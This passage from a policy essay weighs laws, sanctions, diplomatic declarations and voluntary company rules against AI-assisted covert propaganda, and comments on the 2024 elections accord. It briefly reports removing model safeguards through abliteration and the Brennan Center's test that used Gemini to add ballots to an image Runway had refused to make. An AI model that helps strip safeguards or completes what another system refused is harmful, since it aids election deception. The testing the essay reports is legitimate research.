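The labelling duty in Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market have a few extra months to start marking output. Providers must mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Users must disclose deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video). They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text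 and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

An operator posting as fifty invented citizens would ignore the duty to disclose, since disclosure would defeat the purpose. The provider's mark might survive if the operator pasted the text unchanged, but rewording weakens it. The main effect on propaganda may be indirect. Once honest publishers label their material, an unlabeled deepfake is at least a breach of the rules, and a social media company can remove it without first deciding whether its message is true.

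The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the only one of these instruments that requires developers to examine persuasion before release. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions extended conversations in which people do not notice the influence. Signatories must test their models for this ability, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

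These duties apply only to the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the probable base for CopyCop's articles, on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly a fourteenth of the threshold. The Commission can designate smaller models, but the code's manipulation tests do not cover the ordinary open-weight models that an operator can use to write posts.

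China has also required online services to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video since September 2025. The rules protect the public in mainland China and do not require Chinese firms to label what they post on X, which the government blocks there.

### Sanctions and prosecutions

Sanctions are the one kind of law that names particular operators. In October 2024 the EU created a sanctions regime for people and organisations involved in Russia's destabilising activities abroad, including information manipulation. It freezes their assets, bans Europeans from giving them money or economic resources, and bars listed individuals from entering the EU. In December 2025 the EU added John Mark Dougan, the American in Moscow behind CopyCop, to the list. Britain has its own list and recently announced 31 more sanctions aimed at Russian disinformation networks, according to a statement to a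 UN committee, *The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity* (Thicknesse, 2026).

A 2018 executive order allows the United States to sanction foreigners who interfere in its elections. The Treasury used it against the Moscow centre that had built its own AI server. American companies generally may not provide services to anyone on the sanctions list, so a provider such as OpenAI would have to refuse the centre even if it dropped its own rule against influence operations.

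The duty's usefulness depends on how well the company knows its customers. The United States sanctioned Rossiya Segodnya, the state media group that owns Sputnik, in September 2024, yet Sputnik contributors later used Claude, and Anthropic identified them afterward from their work. A contractor can also register a new company whose name is not on any sanctions list.

In March 2022 the EU also acted against open propaganda by banning RT and Sputnik broadcasts within its territory, and its General Court upheld the ban that July. The ban is closer to the 1936 approach than to the providers' policies because it applies even if a station openly identifies itself.

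Some countries have made covert influence a crime. Britain's National Security Act 2023 created an offence of foreign interference, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. It covers people acting for a foreign power who misrepresent who they are or whom they work for. Such laws can deter a local helper whom the police can reach, such as someone in London paid by a Russian contractor to place articles, but they have much less effect on the contractor.

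### The diplomatic proposals of 2026

Governments discussed AI risks intensively in late 2026, but the main proposals concern accidents, weapons and loss of control much more than propaganda. On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says others may still join. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including the new signatories Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft appear on both lists.

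The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, especially for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. They did not mention influence operations, disinformation or elections. They also agreed to share information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control and other signs of serious harm. A government could argue that a large propaganda campaign is a sign of serious harm, but nobody has committed to reporting one.

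In the one passage of the Paris Call that does bear on propaganda, developers acknowledged the risk of removing a model's safeguards and named abliteration, one of the methods used to make uncensored versions of Llama. Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing open-weight models, signed. But the developers promised only to acknowledge the problem, and stressed that they wanted to preserve the benefits of open-weight models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a French safety group's complaint that the whole document lacks teeth.

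An earlier text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Paris, February 2025), was broader on this point. It included a promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", but it was no more binding and did not define "information integrity". Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China but not the United States or Britain, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025).

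Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. The last aim includes keeping AI "out of the hands of bad actors", which could cover propagandists, but the announcement does not mention them.

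This omission came despite British concern about AI propaganda. Four weeks earlier, Thicknesse had told the UN committee that AI would spread disinformation faster and target it more precisely, and that the Russian government spent about £1.3 billion a year on manipulating information. Britain seems to be handling propaganda through sanctions and national defence while negotiating over AI safety. Russia and China both belong to the G20, so adding propaganda to the compact would reopen the old argument about information security.

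UN Secretary-General António Guterres has come closest to linking AI propaganda to arms control. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that on 23 November he asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that AI had "turbocharged the spread of falsehoods", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He listed this as one of three dangers to peace, alongside AI on the battlefield and an uncontrolled race between countries and companies. He called for a binding treaty only on autonomous weapons. To counter falsehoods, he wanted people to defuse tensions in person and technology companies to detect disinformation campaigns, as providers and social media companies already do.

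China's draft export controls, published on 16 October, are a state-imposed form of supplier control. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes 23 additions related to AI. The draft would ban the export of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence or central government functions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through an API, and that it exempts technology already released as open source.

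The controls apply by type of technology, and the draft has no rule on covert propaganda. The DeepSeek and Qwen models that operators can already download would stay available. If Chinese companies later published fewer of their best models, foreign propagandists would have fewer substitutes for ChatGPT and Claude, but Chinese contractors could still use those models at home.

### Fewer government investigators in the United States

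While governments were debating new rules, the United States dismantled much of its own capacity to detect foreign influence operations.

| Office | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Global Engagement Center, State Department | Tracked and exposed foreign propaganda abroad | Congress let its authority lapse in December 2024, and the department closed its smaller successor in April 2025 |
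| Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Investigated covert foreign campaigns and warned companies about them | The attorney general disbanded it in February 2025 |
| Election disinformation staff, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Helped election officials respond to false claims | The agency put them on leave in February 2025 |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Combined intelligence from different agencies | The director announced in August 2025 that other offices would absorb its main functions |

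The administration argued that such offices had become a means of censoring Americans. The complaint had some basis, since the Global Engagement Center had funded a British organisation that also rated American news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation. But the center's task was to counter propaganda abroad, and closing it ended that work. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the State Department was also ending agreements to cooperate with European governments against foreign disinformation.

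The order that disbanded the FBI task force also limited criminal charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The 1938 law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government or other foreign client to register and label their material. It is the American statute closest in purpose to the providers' ban on hiding a sponsor.

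Other American agencies can still investigate, and foreign governments have kept or expanded similar offices. France still runs VIGINUM, and Britain plans a National Centre for Information Defence to detect hostile campaigns. But the American closures especially affect providers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American and would normally look first to their own government for warnings. The companies also pass findings to the authorities, which now have fewer specialists to act on them.

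Intelligence agencies can sometimes learn things that a provider cannot. The Treasury knew that Russian military intelligence had paid for the Moscow centre's server, but OpenAI could not have learned this from its logs because the centre ran its AI tools privately.

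## Can voluntary restrictions do the work of a treaty?

Voluntary restrictions can do only a small part of the work of a treaty. A treaty against covert propaganda would bind the governments that commission it, while a provider's rules apply only to the people who use its models. Voluntary restraint has done a lot to limit nuclear exports and tests, but in those cases a few governments controlled something hard to make and could often notice when someone did not comply. Providers of language models have few of those advantages. The AI industry's main joint promise about political deception, the elections accord of February 2024, left out text, included no system for checking compliance, and ran only to the end of that year.

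### How earlier voluntary arrangements fared

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main nuclear exporters began meeting the following year and agreed on conditions for their sales. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 member governments, which apply its non-binding guidelines through their own export laws. The guidelines have made it slower and more expensive to build a bomb, but some buyers got around them. Pakistan used centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008 the United States also persuaded the group to exempt India, a friendly country that has never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

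Iraq made chemical weapons in the 1980s partly from ingredients it bought from ordinary Western companies. In response, Australia brought exporting countries together in 1985 to coordinate their export controls. The Australia Group now has more than 40 members and keeps common lists of chemicals, equipment and disease agents. It also has a "no undercut" policy, under which a member that wants to approve a sale another member has refused must consult that member first. Otherwise each refusal would hand the order to a competitor. Russia and China do not belong to the group, so buyers can still try suppliers there.

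Nuclear testing has stopped twice by voluntary restraint. The pause that Schelling discussed began in 1958 and ended in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. The nuclear powers stopped again between 1990 and 1996. The treaty meant to make that halt permanent has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not. Yet in the 25 years after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device. The countries that had tested most had the least to learn from more tests. Seismic stations can also detect even fairly small explosions, so a government that tests can expect others to notice and perhaps follow.

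Companies that make DNA to order have tried a similar arrangement, because a few of the possible sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several leading firms formed a consortium whose members check customers and screen orders for such sequences. Members say they account for about 80% of world capacity. But in a test reported in 2024, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 sent them. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that print short pieces of DNA, which removes the supplier's control much as an open-weight model does.

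In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from files, to help them find terrorist material. When one company removes a video, it can add the video's hash, and the others can search for matches. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in 24 hours, but users kept editing the video, and the company counted more than 800 distinct versions. Outsiders cannot inspect the database, so they cannot tell how many of the hashes come from lawful material, such as news footage.

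### Applying the conditions to AI

Voluntary limits seem to work best when there are few suppliers, the product is hard to copy, and the members share an interest, can check on one another, and don't leave.

| Condition | Text | Images and video | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | No, many models write well enough | No, free tools are common | Partly, since few companies sell the most reliable ones |
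| Hard to copy | No | No | For some months, until open-weight models catch up |
| Shared interest | Weak among states that run propaganda | Somewhat stronger, since any politician can be the victim of a fake | Strongest, since agents can also carry out cyberattacks |
| Means of checking | Poor, because rewording removes most traces | Better, through watermarks, though users can strip some of them | Good for the provider, poor for everyone else |
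| Members who stay | Providers often rewrite their rules | Providers have recently loosened some safeguards | Too early to judge |

The number of providers matters because an operator needs only one. Suppose each of ten providers would catch a given operator 90% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would miss the operator is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three providers, it would be 27%. Sharing information lowers these odds, because a provider that detects the operator can warn the others.

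Image generators already undercut one another. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. The testers asked Runway, which makes image and video generators, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, and it drew the scene with ordinary mail instead. They then gave the picture to Google's Gemini and asked it to add the ballots, which it did. Under a no-undercut policy, Google would at least have had to find out what Runway had refused and why.

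AI agents are the best candidates for supplier control because propagandists still have reasons to prefer closed models for long tasks. But this advantage is temporary. Nuclear exporters can delay a weapons programme by years, while AI companies that jointly refused to supply agents to propagandists would probably delay their operations by months, unless Chinese developers joined the refusal.

### The elections accord of 2024

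Twenty technology companies signed the accord on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. They promised "reasonable precautions" against the use of AI to disrupt elections, according to *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024). The number of signatories later rose to 27. *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* (Munich Security Conference) includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, but not DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral.

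*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024) is narrower than its publicity suggested. It covers convincing AI-made audio, video and images that fake a candidate, election official or other important figure in an election, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. It does not cover written text, which makes up most of the AI work in the threat reports, and it would not normally cover a generated portrait of an invented journalist. It also exempts models meant for research or mainly for business customers.

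The accord's signatories made eight commitments, including to assess their models for risks, look for deceptive content on their platforms, share good practice and tell the public what they were doing. Much of the wording commits them only to try, with phrases such as "seeking to detect" deceptive content and "working toward" attaching machine-readable labels. The Brennan Center objected in 2024 that the accord had no benchmarks and did not require companies to report progress, and that many of its pledges resembled ones that half the companies had made to the Biden administration the previous summer. Three months after the signing, lawmakers and researchers told CyberScoop that they had not seen enough concrete action.

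The fullest assessment of the accord is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It compares companies' replies to Mark Warner, then chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, with their updates for the accord's website and their answers to the Brennan Center's questions. About 85% of signatories replied to Warner, but fewer than half posted an update, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center. Across all three sources, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Google described specific spending, including €25 million for a fact-checking fund, while X replied that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation.

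These figures measure what each company reported, which the researchers accepted without checking. A company could have done more or less than it reported. The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024, but it could not attribute that to the accord. The accord gave outsiders no right to audit the companies and no common measures for comparing them.

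Evidence from 2026 suggests that the accord left no lasting common standard. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) found detailed plans from OpenAI and Anthropic in June, but no updated commitments from Microsoft and no clear election policy at xAI. In the Brennan Center's tests that year, six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about elections, yet every tool asked for fake images, audio or video produced something convincing. When the testers repeated the image tests in October, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had become stricter, answering such requests with cartoons.

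Warner wrote to 25 technology companies that month to complain that they had not kept their promise to remove or label AI fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he told reporters (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). Warner, a Democrat, was up for election in two weeks, and the accord had formally expired. But the Brennan Center's tests support the narrower complaint that companies' safeguards were uneven.

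### Four views of company rules

President Trump treats self-policing as a substitute for law. In September 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with him at the White House. Its promises include internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audits (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a path toward self-regulation but warned that other questions remained unanswered. The reported steps deal with the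 safety of the models and do not mention influence operations.

The best argument that voluntary restrictions can do the work of a treaty against propaganda is constitutional. By September 2026, federal courts had struck down AI deepfake laws in California, Montana and Hawaii on free-speech grounds, according to *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026). A company can refuse to write posts for fifty invented citizens without meeting the constitutional tests that an American law would face. But this argument covers only what companies may do. A company's restrictions offer no protection when the propagandist is that company's own government or uses an open-weight model.

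Others see company rules as a complement to law. In March 2026 letters to technology companies, Warner called voluntary efforts "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" but also "some of the only meaningful interventions" available before that year's elections (Warner, 2026). Lisa Gilbert of the consumer group Public Citizen took the same position when companies signed the 2024 accord, saying in Public Citizen's *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI* that self-policing "will help, but it's not enough".

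OpenAI supports legislation as well as setting its own rules. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) endorses two federal bills. One would prohibit knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, and the other would have a federal commission write voluntary guidelines for election offices. Bernard observes that neither seems to place any burden on the companies whose models make the deceptive content. So OpenAI gives up little by supporting them. How much a law complements company rules depends on whether it binds the companies too.

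On a more hopeful view, voluntary commitments are a first step. The White House commitment says it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start". Europe offers a better precedent. In 2018 online platforms and advertisers agreed to a voluntary EU code against disinformation. When X left it in 2023, Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible, replied that fighting disinformation would soon be a legal duty under the Digital Services Act. Since July 2025 the code has served as a benchmark for judging whether very large platforms comply with that law. A company can still refuse to sign the code, but the law requires it to reduce serious risks either way.

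Critics respond that voluntary promises can relieve the pressure to pass laws. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told reporters that legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers were the only way to reduce AI's harms. In 2024, Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press said that technology companies pledge themselves to "a vague set of democratic standards" in every election cycle and then fail to deliver, as Interface (2024) reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups wrote to the Senate to ask for binding standards and mandatory independent audits. Public Citizen, which had welcomed the elections accord two and a half years earlier, signed the letter.

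The Brennan Center identified a way such a distraction could work. Companies won public goodwill by signing the accord and never had to account for what they did next. It is much harder to show that Congress would have acted without the accord. Lawmakers have disagreed about AI for many other reasons, and courts have rejected some of the state laws that did pass. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with the power to subpoena companies, from 3 January 2027. That will improve the chances of hearings more than of legislation, because Trump can veto bills.

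### Pressure, legitimacy and antitrust

A company can drop its rules when they become a burden. OpenAI and Anthropic have both loosened restrictions on political use, and the White House has pressed Anthropic to remove protections, as The National (2026) noted. Election rules also attract political pressure. Bernard recalls that Trump threatened Zuckerberg with jail after he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave money to support election administration in 2020. A company that bans a propagandist with powerful friends could face similar threats.

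States abandon their commitments too, but leaving a treaty is usually a formal and public act, as when Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty in 2023. Gemini's visible watermark, by contrast, disappeared between two rounds of testing. Companies could narrow that difference by promising several months' notice before weakening a rule on influence operations, and by explaining each change.

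The objection about legitimacy applies even to a company that never gives way. Unelected staff at Anthropic, for example, decide whether an exile group's campaign is activism or deception. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought it uncomfortable that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight", according to the Associated Press coverage of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*).

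One reply is that private bodies make such decisions all the time. Newspaper editors choose which letters to print, and printers can turn down jobs. Governments would also be dangerous judges of propaganda, especially when the user opposes one of them. This reply is convincing for a rule against fake identities, which people of most political views can accept. It is weaker when a provider judges whether a claim is misleading, and weaker still when a few companies supply a tool that many people need for work. An independent appeals body would help. Meta has had one, the Oversight Board, since 2020. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, but it depends on Meta's money.

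Rivals that cooperate on rules also risk breaking antitrust law, which in the United States forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, arguing that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The suit concerns the pace of development, so it does not directly threaten the companies' bans on propagandists.

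The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. If OpenAI tells Anthropic about an account and Anthropic investigates for itself, each company still makes its own decision. A joint blacklist would be riskier, because an advertising agency wrongly placed on it could lose every major supplier at once and claim that competitors had organised a boycott. A good motive might not be a sufficient defence. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of dress manufacturers that refused to supply shops selling copied designs, although the group argued that it was protecting its members from piracy. An agreement among AI companies to shut out whole countries or slow their own products would also be harder to defend than sharing warnings.

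### Options short of a treaty

Governments and companies could build on the present rules without first agreeing on a worldwide ban.

The easiest improvement is a common reporting standard. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* recommends following the Santa Clara Principles, which set out what social media companies should disclose, including enforcement numbers and the accuracy of automated decisions. For influence operations, a provider could publish every six months:

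- how many suspected operations it investigated, and how many it closed without action
- how long each confirmed operation had used its models before a ban
- how many bans it reversed, and why
- how many banned operations it found active again after three and twelve months

Common definitions would matter as much as the numbers, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently apply the lower steps of the Breakout Scale differently.

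Shared indicators would make it harder for operators to move between providers. The terrorist-content database is a useful model, but hashes would miss most reworded text, so providers would need to pool the indicators they already exchange case by case. Each provider should check its own evidence before acting, or one company's mistake could lock an innocent activist out of every service. Warner also wants companies to share methods for detecting AI-generated media and to write labelling requirements into their contracts with resellers. Those contracts could also require resellers to investigate influence operations.

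Audits would let outsiders test the published claims. The Brennan Center proposes that companies pay into a common fund, with a board of independent experts supervising the auditors. Auditors could check threat reports using a modest random sample of published and unpublished cases. If 5% of a provider's conclusions were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 60 randomly chosen cases would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. Finding none would be good evidence that the error rate was below 5%, though auditors would still know nothing about operations the provider had missed. Under the White House commitment, the companies have already accepted outside audits of their internal controls in principle.

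A law could also set minimum terms, as the 1936 broadcasting convention sought to do for radio stations. It could require large providers to ban covert influence work, give notice before weakening that ban, and offer a real appeal. In the United States, even a reporting requirement could be challenged in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Rules about counting accounts and auditing records would probably be safer from such challenges than rules that force a company to define disinformation.

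None of these measures limits what a government does with its own models, so states would have to restrict their own conduct. They could start with specific promises, such as never to impersonate election officials or real aid organisations, and never to run fake accounts about vaccines during an epidemic. They could also accept a provider's ban on influence operations in their military contracts, instead of demanding permission for any lawful use.

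One government can promise to give up covert propaganda without waiting for its rivals. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and within three years other countries, including the Soviet Union, had signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme. A promise about propaganda would be just as hard to verify. AI providers' threat reports could expose some violations, but only those by operators who still used closed models.
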